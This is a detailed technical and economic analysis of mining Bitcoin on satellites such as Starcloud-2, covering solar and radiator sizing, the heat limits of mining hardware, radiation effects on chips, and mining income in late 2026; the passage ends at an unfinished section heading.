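Outside the atmosphere, each square meter facing the Sun receives about 1,361 watts. Ordinary silicon cells turn about 20 percent of that into electricity, so a square meter fully covered with new cells would produce 272 watts. A real panel produces less because it has gaps and frames, its wiring loses power, and its cells become less efficient as they warm up. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), an independent cost analysis, uses SpaceX's Starlink V3 satellite as a guide, whose 257 square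 meters of panel produce 50.4 kilowatts, or 196 watts per square meter.

Radiation also damages the cells, and estimates of how quickly vary widely. Forethought assumes that cheap silicon cells lose 8 percent of their output a year, in line with small satellites whose cells lost 10 to 15 percent in their first six months. Johnston says in *Greetings, Earthlings*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, that panels lose a few percent a year. *Why we should train AI in space*, a white paper by Starcloud's founders (Feilden, Oltean and Johnston, 2024), cited a loss of just 0.15 percent a year. That is close to the rate Forethought reports for a type of cell that costs about a hundred times as much per watt, but the white paper's design uses silicon. The founders expect very thin silicon cells to heal some of the damage when they get warm.

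| Assumptions | Panel for 1 kilowatt | Panel for 8 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|
| New cells, no gaps or other losses | 3.7 m² | 29 m² |
| Losses as on Starlink V3 | 5.1 m² | 41 m² |
| The same, with sunlight 95% of the time | 5.4 m² | 43 m² |
| The same, with full power after five years at 3% loss a year | 6.2 m² | 50 m² |
| The same, with full power after five years at 8% loss a year | 8.1 m² | 65 m² |

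These areas fit Johnston's description of the satellite. In an October 2025 interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Star Cloud founder defends space-based GPU compute* (2025), he put the wingspan of its panels at 30 meters. A strip that long would need to be 1.4 to 2.2 meters wide to supply 8 kilowatts.

Only a customer who needs constant power has to pay for the larger panels in the last two rows. A miner can start with 41 square meters of panels and switch off chips as their output falls. If output falls 8 percent a year, the panels would still produce 5.3 kilowatts in sunlight after five years and would average about 6.5 kilowatts over that period.

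Starcloud-1's solar panels were so small that it ran on batteries much of the time, according to MCJ's *AI Hits a Power Wall. Starcloud Launches Data Centers Into Orbit* (2026), another interview with Johnston. The satellite drew about a kilowatt at its peak. The small panels explain how Starcloud-2 could generate 100 times as much power as Starcloud-1 while drawing only eight or ten times as much.

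### What the eightfold claim compares

Johnston's eightfold figure is fair for an average site on Earth. Feilden and colleagues put the advantage at "over 5 times" because they compare orbit with American solar farms, which do better than average.

The white paper assumes that such a farm averages 24 percent of its maximum output, against 95 percent in orbit, and adds 40 percent for the stronger sunlight:

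0.95 ÷ 0.24 × 1.4 = 5.5.

Forethought compares orbit with good sites on Earth and finds an advantage of three to five times.

These ratios are for new panels. A panel that loses 8 percent a year averages 82 percent of its original output over five years, which reduces the white paper's ratio from 5.5 to 4.5. Forethought assumes that a satellite lasts five years and power equipment on the ground lasts 20. A panel in orbit would produce as much energy in five years as one on the ground does in about 23, so their lifetime output would be similar. The main gain from orbit is that the energy arrives sooner and almost without interruption.

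Johnston's claim of constant sunlight applies to an orbit about 1,200 kilometers up, well above the 600 to 850 kilometers planned for Starcloud's constellation. Radiation is stronger at 1,200 kilometers, and Johnston told MCJ that the solar cells would probably need a glass cover there. A lower orbit exposes the cells to less radiation but passes through Earth's shadow for part of the year.

### Why cold space does not cool a chip

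A miner on the ground loses its heat to air or water flowing past. Deep space is much colder, only about three degrees above absolute zero, but it is a vacuum, which slows heat loss as it does in a thermos flask. With no air or water to carry heat away, a chip in orbit would get hotter until it failed unless its heat had another outlet.

The satellite therefore has to move the heat itself. The chip warms a metal plate, a liquid carries the heat from the plate to the radiator, and the radiator gives it off as infrared light. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a mining chip turns into heat, so if the chips draw 8 kilowatts, the radiator has to shed about 8 kilowatts. The solar panels shed their own waste heat from their front and back.

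The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the heat that leaves each square meter of a surface:

heat per face = ε × σ × T⁴.

T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273), and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity, ε, is the fraction of a perfect emitter's radiation that the surface gives off, about 0.9 for white radiator paint. At 60°C, or 333 kelvins, each painted face radiates about 630 watts per square meter. A flat panel radiating from both faces sheds about 1,260 watts per square meter of panel, so it would need 6.4 square meters to shed 8 kilowatts if nothing warmed it from outside.

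The Sun and Earth do warm it. White paint absorbs about 9 percent of the sunlight that hits it, which adds 122 watts per square meter if one face points at the Sun. Sunlight reflected from Earth adds up to 18 watts. Earth also gives off infrared light of its own, and white paint absorbs infrared about as well as it emits it. At a height of around 600 kilometers, that adds roughly 105 watts, counting both faces. The full calculation is

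net heat shed = 2 × ε × σ × T⁴ − absorbed heat.

At 60°C, this comes to 1,257 − 245, or about 1,010 watts per square meter of panel, and 8 kilowatts needs 7.9 square meters.

Feilden and colleagues use almost the same equation but apply the 9 percent absorption figure to Earth's infrared as well as to sunlight, and Forethought repeats the mistake. The white paper concludes that a panel at 20°C can shed a net 633 watts per square meter. With the right absorption for infrared, and with both faces exposed to Earth, it can shed only about 520. The radiator therefore has to be about a fifth larger, which is inconvenient but does not threaten the design.

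Because the temperature enters as a fourth power, a slightly hotter radiator can be much smaller:

| Radiator temperature | Heat shed by each face | Net heat shed per m² of panel | Radiator for 8 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 377 W/m² | 510 W | 15.7 m² |
| 40°C | 491 W/m² | 740 W | 10.9 m² |
| 60°C | 629 W/m² | 1,010 W | 7.9 m² |
| 80°C | 794 W/m² | 1,340 W | 6.0 m² |
| 100°C | 989 W/m² | 1,730 W | 4.6 m² |

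Johnston told Sequoia Capital that a heat pump could take 60°C liquid from the chips and raise the radiator to 100°C. A heat pump works like a refrigerator and needs power to run. To move 8 kilowatts of heat from 60°C to 100°C, a perfect pump would use about 1 kilowatt and a real one perhaps 2. The radiator also has to shed the heat from that power, so it shrinks only from 7.9 square meters to between 5 and 6, while the satellite needs another 5 to 10 square meters of solar panel to run the pump. A heat pump therefore doesn't look worthwhile for a satellite of this size, and Forethought also found that heat pumps aren't worth the trouble.

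### How hot a mining machine can run

The other way to get a hotter radiator is to run hotter chips. Manufacturers of mining machines usually publish temperature limits for the coolant. Bitmain's *S21 XP Hyd. Product Manual* (2024) allows coolant to enter at 20 to 50°C in a liquid-cooled machine that makes 473 TH/s from 5,676 watts. Bitmain's *S21 XP+ Hyd. Product Manual* (2025) gives the same range for the next version, which uses less energy, 11.0 J/TH.

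At the recommended flow of 8 to 10 liters of water a minute, the machine warms the coolant by 8 to 10°C. Coolant that enters at the 50°C limit therefore leaves at about 60°C, and the radiator averages about 55°C at most. The worked example's radiator temperature of 60°C is slightly higher than Bitmain allows.

Running near the limit also wastes energy. Transistors leak more current when they are hot, even while switched off. Bitmain rates the S21 XP Hyd. at 12.0 J/TH for coolant up to 35°C but 13.4 J/TH at 50°C. The choice for an 8-kilowatt miner would be:

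- coolant entering at 50°C, with 8.5 square meters of radiator and 597 TH/s;
- coolant entering at 35°C, with 10.9 square meters of radiator and 667 TH/s.

The cooler miner makes 12 percent more guesses than the hotter one but needs 2.4 square meters more radiator. To match it, the hotter miner would need almost another kilowatt of power, which means about 5 square meters more solar panel, a bit more radiator and more chips. A miner in orbit would therefore probably do better to keep its chips cool.

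GPUs face a similar trade-off at slightly higher temperatures. Gaalema, Indyk and Staley (2026), in *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels*, estimate that Nvidia's Rubin GPU could take coolant at up to 60°C before it had to slow down. They extrapolate that it would then use about a third more energy for the same AI output than with a radiator at 35°C. Mining machines as sold therefore have no advantage in heat tolerance. The S21 XP Hyd. manual gives no limit for the chips themselves, and a company that rebuilt the machine for space might be able to run it somewhat above 50°C.

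Mining machines do have the advantage of spreading their heat across hundreds of chips. An Nvidia B200 puts out about a kilowatt from one package, and Starcloud has made its own heatsinks to remove that heat. If the S21 XP Hyd. has between 200 and 500 chips, each gives off only 10 to 30 watts, which a simple metal plate can collect.

An air-cooled miner would need a new cooling system in space, because its fans would have no air to move. The liquid-cooled type is closer to what a satellite needs, and at 13.8 kilograms it is fairly light for its power. Engineers would still have to replace its power supply, which runs on three-phase alternating current, because solar panels produce direct current. They could also remove parts that a satellite doesn't need. Johnston told MCJ that Starcloud removed 80 percent of the mass of the H100 hardware it flew.

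The coolant would also have to change, because water could freeze in the radiator's pipes when the hardware is off. Without heat from the hardware, the radiator would settle at about −50°C, even with one face in the Sun. TechSpot considers ammonia, which freezes at about −78°C, a more plausible choice than water for SpaceX's planned computing satellite. Starcloud-2's operators could keep the radiator from getting that cold by running the GPUs whenever the miners are off, if the GPUs and miners share a cooling loop.

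### How the numbers compare with published designs

Starcloud-1 cooled its electronics by submerging them in a material that absorbed heat as it melted, so the satellite could compute only in bursts. Starcloud-2 will be the company's first satellite with a pumped liquid loop and a large radiator. Starcloud has not published the radiator's area, but Johnston told MCJ that it would run at about 50°C. At that temperature, by the equation above, shedding 8 kilowatts would take about 9 square meters. He also said that a radiator can shed about 80 percent as much heat toward the Sun as away from it, which is close to the 78 percent the equation gives at 50°C.

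According to TBPN Digest, Starcloud says its radiator has a tenth of the mass per watt of the International Space Station's and costs a hundredth as much per watt. Forethought estimates that the station's radiators shed only about 13 watts per kilogram, which is easy to improve on. At that rate, shedding 8 kilowatts would take 615 kilograms of radiator, more than the mass of the whole Starcloud-2 satellite. A tenfold improvement would bring this down to about 62 kilograms, or 14 percent of the satellite's mass. Part of the gain comes from running the radiator hotter. The station's coolant leaves its radiators at about −40°C, and Forethought calculates that a loop at 20 to 40°C sheds 2.5 to 3.3 times as much heat per square meter. Starcloud would then need lighter construction to provide the remaining factor of three or four. That seems achievable, since Forethought's conservative design reaches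 about 175 watts per kilogram, although nobody has flown one like it.

SpaceX has published more detail about AI1, the first satellite for its planned orbital data centers. Its *Starmind* page lists 120 kilowatts of computing on average and 150 at peak. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft* puts the radiator area at up to 110 square meters, compared with 422 square meters for the space station's 70 kilowatts. According to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, the radiators emit heat from both faces and stay edge-on to the Sun, so they absorb little sunlight.

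Solving the equation for temperature with those figures gives AI1's radiators an average of 57°C at the average power of 120 kilowatts and 74°C at the peak of 150, which is reasonable if the peaks are short. But if SpaceX counted the two faces separately, so that the panels covered only 55 square meters, the radiators would have to run at about 115°C even at average power. That is too hot for the chips without heat pumps, so 110 square meters is probably the area of the panels themselves.

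Quartz (2026) reports that the solar panels on SpaceX's AI1 supply 150 kilowatts at 250 watts per square meter, which implies an area of 600 square meters. New Atlas gives the array's output as 250 kilowatts, perhaps through a mix-up with the 250 watts per square meter. At that output per square meter, Starcloud-2 would need 32 square meters of new panel instead of 41.

Gaalema and colleagues propose a different layout, with no separate radiator. Each of their panels is 1.7 meters square and less than seven millimeters thick, with solar cells on the front, a radiator on the back and a kilowatt of computing in between. The radiator is a vapor chamber, a flat sealed box containing a little water. The water evaporates next to the chips, spreads as vapor, condenses on the cooler parts of the box and returns through a wick, without a pump. Only the back face radiates the computing heat, and it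 is large enough to do this at about 35°C.

That temperature would suit mining, as it is the warmest at which Bitmain's machine still reaches its full efficiency. Mining would also simplify the design, because mining chips barely need to communicate with each other, while panels running a large AI model have to exchange data at 100 gigabytes per second. Eight panels would support 8 kilowatts of mining. Together they would have an area of 23 square meters and a mass of about 72 kilograms, not counting the rest of the satellite. The design relies on solar cells that are 27 percent efficient even when hot, made of silicon with a thin layer of a material called perovskite. With ordinary silicon cells, it would need more panels.

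| Design | Power | Radiator per kilowatt | Satellite mass per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud-2 | 8 kW | About 1.2 m² at 50°C (calculated) | 56 kg |
| SpaceX AI1 | 120 kW on average | 0.9 m² | 14 kg |
| Gaalema and colleagues | 16 MW | 2.9 m², one face only | 9 kg |

*As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026) cites a trade publication's rule of thumb of 13,000 square feet of panel per megawatt. That is 1.2 square meters per kilowatt, which falls in the same range.

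The areas in these designs are believable, but the low masses are less certain because the satellites have not flown. Notebookcheck's *SpaceX lists AI1 satellite cooling specs for Starmind data center in space* puts the first AI1 prototypes in early 2027, and the 16-megawatt satellite is still only a design. Mass per kilowatt matters because the owner pays to launch every kilogram.

### Deployment, leaks and wear

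The equation assumes a radiator is a flat plate at one temperature. A real radiator has to be somewhat larger, because its surface is cooler than the liquid inside and the parts farthest from the pipes are cooler still. Forethought adds 50 percent to the mass of the panels for pumps and pipes, giving 3.6 kilograms per square meter in its conservative case. At that mass, the 10.9 square meters for the cooler miner would weigh about 39 kilograms.

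The solar panels and radiators have to fold up for launch and open without help. Coolant has to cross the folds through joints or flexible hoses, and a radiator that jams half open could leave the chips with too little cooling. Starcloud has tested its design in vacuum chambers on the ground, but Johnston told Sequoia Capital that the company still had to show that the design worked in orbit. The design by Gaalema and colleagues is riskier, because gas-filled tubes would have to unroll an array more than two kilometers long.

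Once the radiator is open, a speck of debris can puncture it. In a pumped system, one hole can drain a whole loop, which is why AI1 has spare loops and shielding. Each vapor chamber panel is sealed separately, so the satellite would lose only one kilowatt if a panel were punctured. The panels have a different problem on the ground, where the air pressure outside is about 25 times the vapor pressure inside. Gaalema and colleagues suggest filling them with helium and letting it escape on the way to space.

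Radiators age as well. If years of sunlight darkened the white paint until it absorbed 18 percent of sunlight instead of 9, the 60°C radiator would need to be 9.2 square meters instead of 7.9. Pumps wear out, and so do the spinning wheels that keep a satellite pointed the right way. Forethought attributes about a fifth of spacecraft failures to the pointing system. A satellite that can't control its direction can lose much of its sunlight.

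Partial failures disrupt mining less than most computing. If one of two cooling loops failed, the operators could switch off half the mining chips and keep earning with the rest, without interrupting a customer's work.

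## How ordinary chips fare in radiation tests and in orbit

In ground tests, ordinary AI chips have kept working after absorbing more radiation than they would receive in five years in low orbit. They make occasional errors, but wrong answers do less harm in mining than in almost any other kind of computing. A fault that cuts the power or stops the controller is a greater risk to a mining machine in orbit.

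### Wear and flipped bits

Fast protons, electrons and heavier atomic nuclei reach a satellite from the Sun, the Van Allen belts and beyond the solar system. Some pass through its walls and into the chips.

Each particle deposits a little energy, and the sum is called the total ionizing dose, which engineers measure in rads (one rad is a hundredth of a joule per kilogram of material). The particles also leave charge trapped in the transistors' thin insulating layers. As the charge builds up, the transistors leak more current and switch at the wrong voltage, until the chip becomes unreliable.

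A single particle can also cause an immediate error, called a single-event upset. The particle leaves a short trail of loose charge, and if the trail crosses a memory cell, it can turn a 0 into a 1. The cell still works, and the error lasts only until the chip writes new data to it.

Manufacturers sell radiation-hardened chips, and Starlink satellites use some. But *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules them out for cheap computing in orbit, because they cost more, perform worse and are several generations behind ordinary chips. Mining chips become outdated especially fast. *Approximate Bitcoin Mining* (Vilim, Duwe and Kumar, 2016) reports that a Bitmain chip of about 2015 made 38.8 billion guesses a second on 10.2 watts, which is 263 J/TH, about 22 times what the S21 XP Hyd. uses. A company that wants to mine in orbit therefore has to use ordinary chips.

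### Google's proton beam

The most detailed public test comes from Google's Project Suncatcher. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues aimed a proton beam at a Trillium TPU, one of Google's AI chips, and at the server that runs it (*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, 2025).

The beam came from a cyclotron at the University of California, Davis. It was eight centimeters wide, enough to cover the processor and the memory stacked beside it. The chip ran at full power with its heatsinks on, so the team aimed the beam from below, where there was less metal in the way. The dose rate ranged from 2 to 1,000 rads a minute. One program tested the memory, a second did mostly arithmetic, and a third ran a transformer, the kind of AI model behind chatbots. The memory program logged its errors and kept running. The other two stopped at the first serious error,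 so the team could tell how much radiation the chip had received before it occurred.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a chip in a sun-synchronous orbit, behind the equivalent of 10 millimeters of aluminum, would absorb about 150 rads a year, or 750 in five years. In testing, the memory began to malfunction after 2,000 rads, about 13 years' worth. The rest of one chip still worked after 15,000 rads, or 100 years' worth. Nvidia's Jetson Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras, did less well in a test cited by *Space AI* (2025), surviving moderate exposure but losing performance.

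Upsets were much more common than permanent damage. The table converts Google's results into waiting times at 150 rads a year.

| Fault | Average dose per fault in the beam | Average wait in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result with no warning | 14 to 20 rads | 5 to 7 weeks |
| Memory error that the chip detects but cannot correct | 44 rads | 3.5 months |
| Server crash caused by its memory | 400 rads | 2.7 years |
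| Server crash caused by its processor | 450 rads | 3 years |
| TPU crash | 5,000 rads | 33 years |

These waits are rough estimates, because a proton beam does not reproduce the mix of particles in orbit. They also depend on heavy shielding. Ten millimeters of aluminum weighs 27 kilograms per square meter, so a box 40 centimeters long and 20 centimeters wide and high would need about 11 kilograms of it. That is nearly the weight of Bitmain's liquid-cooled miner, although the satellite's other parts would provide some of the shielding.

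### Starcloud's tests

Johnston told Sequoia Capital that Starcloud had done two rounds of testing with protons in Knoxville, Tennessee, and one with heavy ions at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. A day in the beam simulated five years in orbit. Starcloud used the results to choose its shielding and to write software that limits the damage from flipped bits. Johnston said a few things had surprised him, but called them core intellectual property and didn't elaborate.

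The Brookhaven round covers the risk from heavy ions, which Google's published test does not. A proton usually has to hit an atom in the chip to release much charge, while a heavy ion leaves a dense trail of charge along its path. Heavy ions are rare in orbit but more likely than protons to destroy a part. NASA used both kinds of beam on the SAKURA-I, a low-power AI chip from EdgeCortix, according to I-Connect007.

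These were all AI chips. Farahani mentions Starcloud's tests of the H100 but no beam test of a mining chip, and expects that preparing mining machines for space would take years of qualification work and millions of dollars.

### Why a wrong guess hardly matters

Johnston argues that AI tolerates flipped bits because its output is already partly random. A chatbot asked twice for a poem writes two different poems, and a flipped bit may only produce another variation. This argument works for answering questions but less well for training, because each training step builds on the numbers from the previous one, and an unnoticed error can spread through the rest of the run. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider one wrong answer in about three million acceptable for a chatbot, but say the effect on training needs more study.

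One wrong bit in the middle of a SHA-256 calculation changes the whole result and spoils that guess. But the next guess starts afresh, and the spoiled one would almost certainly have earned nothing. A kilowatt of miners running at 74 TH/s and earning a share every ten seconds makes 740 trillion guesses per share, so an upset that spoils one guess has a 1 in 740 trillion chance of losing a share. *Experimental evaluation of digitally-verifiable photonic computing for blockchain and cryptocurrency* (2022) likewise notes that when mining with light-based chips, a failed calculation carries no penalty if the nonce would have earned nothing.

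An upset can also make a losing guess look like a winning one. The machine's controller can catch this error by repeating the double hash before it sends the share. Otherwise, the pool will catch it.

Vilim and colleagues at the University of Illinois wanted to exploit this tolerance by building mining chips designed to allow some errors. When a chip adds two 32-bit numbers, a 1 may have to carry from one column to the next, as in ordinary arithmetic, and the circuit has to allow time for a carry to travel across every column. Long carries are rare, so Vilim and colleagues simulated an adder that ignored any carry longer than 16 columns. It was smaller and faster than an exact adder and gave a wrong sum 4.6 times in 100,000.

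One run of SHA-256 relies on 192 of these additions, so if each goes wrong with probability p,

chance of a wrong hash = 1 − (1 − p)^192.

For the 16-column adder, this comes to 0.9 percent, or about 1.8 percent for the double hash that mining requires. The extra speed more than made up for the lost guesses and raised the simulated profit by 15 percent. Running the chip faster than its safe limit and accepting more errors added about another 15 percent. But an adder that ignored carries longer than eight columns got 2.3 percent of its sums wrong. With 192 additions in a row, nearly every hash failed, and the simulated revenue didn't cover the electricity bill.

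These were simulations of a design already old in 2016, and the gains may not carry over to current chips. But a miner that gets 1 percent of its guesses wrong still loses 1 percent of its income.

Radiation should cause far fewer errors than that. Suppose a mining chip suffered upsets as often as Google's TPU gave wrong results, about nine times a year. The cost would depend on where they struck:

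- An upset in the middle of a calculation would spoil one guess.
- An upset in the stored job would spoil the chip's work until the next job arrived, usually within 30 seconds. Nine of these would cost 4.5 minutes a year, less than 0.001 percent of the chip's income.
- An upset in a setting that new jobs do not rewrite, such as the clock speed, could stop the chip until someone restarted it. If the controller restarted every chip once an hour, nine of these would cost at most nine hours a year, or 0.1 percent.

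The true number could be higher or lower than nine. A mining chip is much smaller than a TPU and holds little memory, so it has fewer places where a particle can flip a bit. But manufacturers run mining chips at very low voltages to save energy, which makes each bit easier to flip. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) lists voltage, layout, manufacturing process and shielding among the factors that determine how sensitive a chip is. Even a hundred times as many upsets would do little harm if they struck only calculations and stored jobs.

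### Faults that stop the machine

Error tolerance doesn't protect a chip from latch-up, in which a particle switches on an unintended path through the chip and a large current flows through it until something cuts the supply or the chip burns out. NASA quotes a radiation tester who has sometimes seen a flash of light or a scorch mark.

The usual defense against latch-up is a circuit that monitors the current and cuts the power when the current jumps. This is harder on a mining board, because a kilowatt of chips fed at 12 volts draws about 83 amps, and an extra amp through one chip could go unnoticed. But a latch-up generally needs about a volt to sustain itself, and the hashing circuits run well below that. The parts most at risk are probably those that run at higher voltages, including the chips' communication circuits, the controller and the power converters.

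One failed part in a mining machine can disable many healthy chips. Manufacturers commonly wire the chips on a board in series, so that power and data pass from one to the next, and one dead chip can stop the whole board. A single small computer also controls the machine, collecting jobs from the pool and handing them out. Google's server would have crashed about once every 17 months, counting faults in both its processor and its memory. If a miner's controller crashed that often and restarted itself within a few minutes, the loss would be trivial, but mining would end if its storage failed and it couldn't restart.

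Johnston similarly told Sequoia Capital that Starcloud's H100 had been extremely resilient in orbit but that the power delivery and the solid-state drives might need more attention. *AI Infrastructure in Space* also warns that a reliable AI chip does not guarantee a reliable service, and recommends watchdogs (timers that restart a computer when it stops responding) and a safe mode. A miner could combine these with a radiation-hardened controller and still use ordinary hashing chips. The controller does little work, so an old, slow design would be good enough.

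Spares are a cheap way to make up for mining chips that fail. Johnston told Observer that a failure rate even 10 percent higher in space than on Earth would wipe out the energy savings, but he was talking about GPUs, which cost about $30,000 per kilowatt. Mining machines cost about $1,000 per kilowatt, and the S21 XP Hyd. weighs a little over 2 kilograms per kilowatt. Flying a fifth more mining chips than needed would therefore add about $200 and just under half a kilogram per kilowatt. The same margin for GPUs would cost $6,000. The spares would help only if the designers wired the chips so that one failure did not disable the others.

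### Starcloud-1

Starcloud-1 reached orbit on November 2, 2025. The 60-kilogram satellite carried five Nvidia GPUs, of which the H100 was by far the most powerful, and drew about a kilowatt at peak. Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2025) says the satellite's main purpose was to test whether a high-power GPU could run reliably in a vacuum, under radiation and through repeated heating and cooling.

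The satellite trained NanoGPT, a small language model, on the complete works of Shakespeare. It also answered prompts with Gemma, a Google AI model that anyone can download and that some reports confused with the larger Gemini. Its first commercial work was processing data from Capella Space's radar satellites.

One of the five GPUs, an A6000, failed during launch, according to The Next Web. A launch lasts minutes, so vibration is a more likely cause than radiation. A mining machine would go through the same vibration with hundreds of chips, each with solder joints that could fail.

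The H100 did better. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that it had never needed a restart because of a chip fault, and Observer reported the same on March 30, 2026. By then the satellite had been in orbit for just under five months, so neither account shows how the chip was doing after a year.

Five months without a restart is also weak evidence of the H100's reliability in orbit. If the H100 crashed as rarely as Google's TPU, it would need a restart about once in 33 years. At the TPU's error rate, it would have given about four wrong results in five months of continuous use, but a wrong result does not force a restart and might not show up in Johnston's count. The H100 also ran only in bursts, so it had fewer chances to fail.

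The radiation dose also depends on the satellite's height. Observer puts it at roughly 200 miles, or 320 kilometers, while Starcloud plans to fly its later constellation at 600 to 850 kilometers. The inner Van Allen belt dips toward Earth over the South Atlantic, and a satellite at the greater height passes through more of it on each crossing, so it could easily collect several times the dose. At 320 kilometers, air drag brings a small satellite down within months unless it has an engine to hold its height, which makes a five-year test there difficult.

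### Google's satellites

On October 1, 2026, Google launched its own prototype satellite, which the satellite imaging company Planet helped build. Mediasat's *Google sends prototype satellite for space data centers into orbit* (2026) reports that the satellite carries four TPUs on a one-year mission, which the project's leader, Travis Beals, called "a very minimal test" of whether the chips can run in space.

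Business Today's *Google’s AI satellite sends first poem from space using onboard chip* reports that Google's satellite generates only a kilowatt and runs one TPU at a time for about 20 minutes. Mediasat puts the run time at 15 minutes and attributes it to the limits of the cooling system. The satellite has already sent down a haiku written by Gemma. Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027, with more power and laser links between them.

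This flight has an advantage over Starcloud-1 because Google has published beam results to compare with the results from orbit. But the short sessions will produce few errors. Even if one TPU ran for 20 minutes on each of about 15 orbits a day, it would give roughly two wrong results a year at the rate measured in the beam. The mission should provide more evidence about wear, since the chips absorb radiation whether or not they are running.

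### Earlier cryptocurrency hardware

The cryptocurrency hardware that flew before Starcloud was used for tasks other than mining. A wallet, which stores secret keys and signs payments with them, can run on a small general-purpose processor, and so can a node.

*Blockchain in Space Industry* (Torky, Gaber and Hassanien, 2020) reports that SpaceChain launched its first blockchain node in February 2018. The node's software was built around Qtum, a cryptocurrency that uses proof of stake. Qtum's network chooses who adds the next block according to the coins they hold, without a race to compute hashes, so running its software as designed could not have mined any Bitcoin. The paper also proposes satellites that act as miners.

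A processor on one of these satellites could in principle have run Bitcoin mining software. At 10 million guesses a second, it would take about two billion years on average to find a block at a difficulty of 145 trillion. But it would find a share at a difficulty of 1 about every seven minutes, so a pool that accepted such easy shares could have credited a satellite years ago. Basu reported in March 2026 that nobody had yet mined Bitcoin in space, which suggests that nobody had done this, or at least that nobody had announced it. The report doesn't rule out that a satellite has earned some other cryptocurrency, but Starcloud claims a first only for Bitcoin.

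### What a few chips can show about mining

A single chip is weak evidence of how often others like it will fail. If H100s lasted only 50 days on average in orbit, too short to be useful for business, one in 20 would still run for five months. Starcloud-1's success therefore just about rules out an average that short, but it is consistent with an average of either one year or ten. Google's beam tests support a longer life, but for a different chip.

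Mining chips could provide better statistics because each machine contains many of them. If the S21 XP Hyd. has 200 to 500 chips, a kilowatt's worth is about 35 to 90. If that many ran on Starcloud-2 for a year without a failure, Starcloud could be 95 percent confident that the annual failure rate is below about 9 percent with 35 chips, or 3 percent with 90. A 50-watt board with two to four chips would provide little more evidence than the H100 already has. In either case, a failed controller or power supply could end the experiment before it produced much data on the hashing chips.

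Good test results would also go out of date. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note that manufacturers change their designs and production so often that engineers have to keep retesting the same parts. Miners also replace their machines every few years, and the newer chips usually have smaller transistors. Chips used to become less sensitive to single particles with each generation, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that this trend stops after the 5-nanometer generation.

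A beam test could provide some answers before launch. Engineers could give a mining board an easy target, so that it normally returns many shares a second, and count how many fewer arrive when the beam is on. The drop would measure the lost guesses, and a sudden rise in current that lasted until they cut the power would reveal a latch-up.

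## What mining machines earn on the ground

Mining pools pay the same for work done in orbit as for work done in Texas, so an orbital miner's income depends on the market on Earth. In early December 2026, efficient machines were earning about $515 per kilowatt at an annual rate, before the cost of power, roughly half the rate in October.

### Price, difficulty and fees

Bitcoin fell below $42,000 on the weekend of December 5 and 6, according to WAM's *Bitcoin falls below $42,000 for first time since 2024* (2026). The Israeli news site Ynet, in *נחתך בחצי תוך חודש* (2026), put the price at about $44,500 after a partial recovery. That is about half the price at the start of the year and about a third of the record of more than $126,000 set in October 2025.

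The Korea Times' *Bitcoin slides closer to $50,000 as tech doubts deepen* (2026) attributes the latest fall in Bitcoin's price to fears that advances in AI threaten the encryption behind cryptocurrencies. An analyst at the bank Standard Chartered told clients that the danger is to old Bitcoin wallets, not the blockchain. The lower price still hurts miners, because the network pays them in bitcoins.

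Mining difficulty has not fallen with Bitcoin's price. It rose 7.61 percent on November 27, to 145.09 trillion, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). Each reset depends on mining over the previous two weeks, so difficulty can rise just before the price drops. Transaction fees added only 0.61 percent to the subsidy in the two weeks before the reset.

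Hashprice is the expected daily income from one unit of hash rate, usually one petahash per second (PH/s), or 1,000 TH/s. It combines Bitcoin's price, mining difficulty, the block subsidy and fees into one figure. *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026) reports that hashprice was $19.04 on December 6, the lowest ever.

Hashprice was about $37 at the end of 2025. It fell below $32 on February 5, 2026, a record low at the time, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Hashprice Hits Record Low as BTC Falls Below $70,000* (2026). Many miners then switched machines off, and by late July difficulty was down to 126.23 trillion, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026). By October 22 bitcoin was above $80,000, and COINTURK's *Bitcoin ağ gücü 1 ZH seviyesine çıkarak yeniden yükselişe geçti* put hashprice back at about $37. Hashprice then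 fell by almost half in six weeks.

Miners' earnings are likely to improve somewhat. Belov cites an estimate that mining difficulty will fall by 6.59 percent at the next reset, around December 11. If bitcoin's price stays the same, that would raise hashprice by 7 percent, to about $20.40.

### The income of one kilowatt

The Antminer S21 XP uses 13.5 joules per terahash, so each kilowatt of power produces 74 TH/s, about one 14-millionth of the network's 1.04 ZH/s. The network issues 450 new bitcoins a day, and the kilowatt's share is about 0.000032 bitcoins a day, or 0.0117 a year.

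At $86,000 per bitcoin, close to the price at the end of 2025, this is worth about $1,000 a year. At the December 6 hashprice, which corresponds to about $43,700 per bitcoin, it is worth $515 a year, including transaction fees but before the pool's fee. At that hashprice, Starcloud-2 would earn about $4,100 a year if it used all 8 kilowatts for mining.

Mining income is proportional to the bitcoin price and inversely proportional to difficulty. The table shows the yearly income from one kilowatt of mining power at 13.5 J/TH and current fees.

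| Difficulty | Bitcoin at $44,000 | At $60,000 | At $86,000 | At $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 trillion (late July 2026) | $600 | $810 | $1,170 | $1,350 |
| 145 trillion (early December 2026) | $520 | $710 | $1,010 | $1,180 |
| 156 trillion (record, late 2025) | $480 | $660 | $940 | $1,100 |
| 290 trillion (twice the present level) | $260 | $350 | $510 | $590 |

Two of these prices are Standard Chartered's new forecasts, $60,000 for the end of 2026 and $100,000 for the end of 2027. The bank had previously predicted $100,000 and $200,000, according to Ynet, so its forecasts are an unreliable basis for planning a satellite.

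### What miners pay for power

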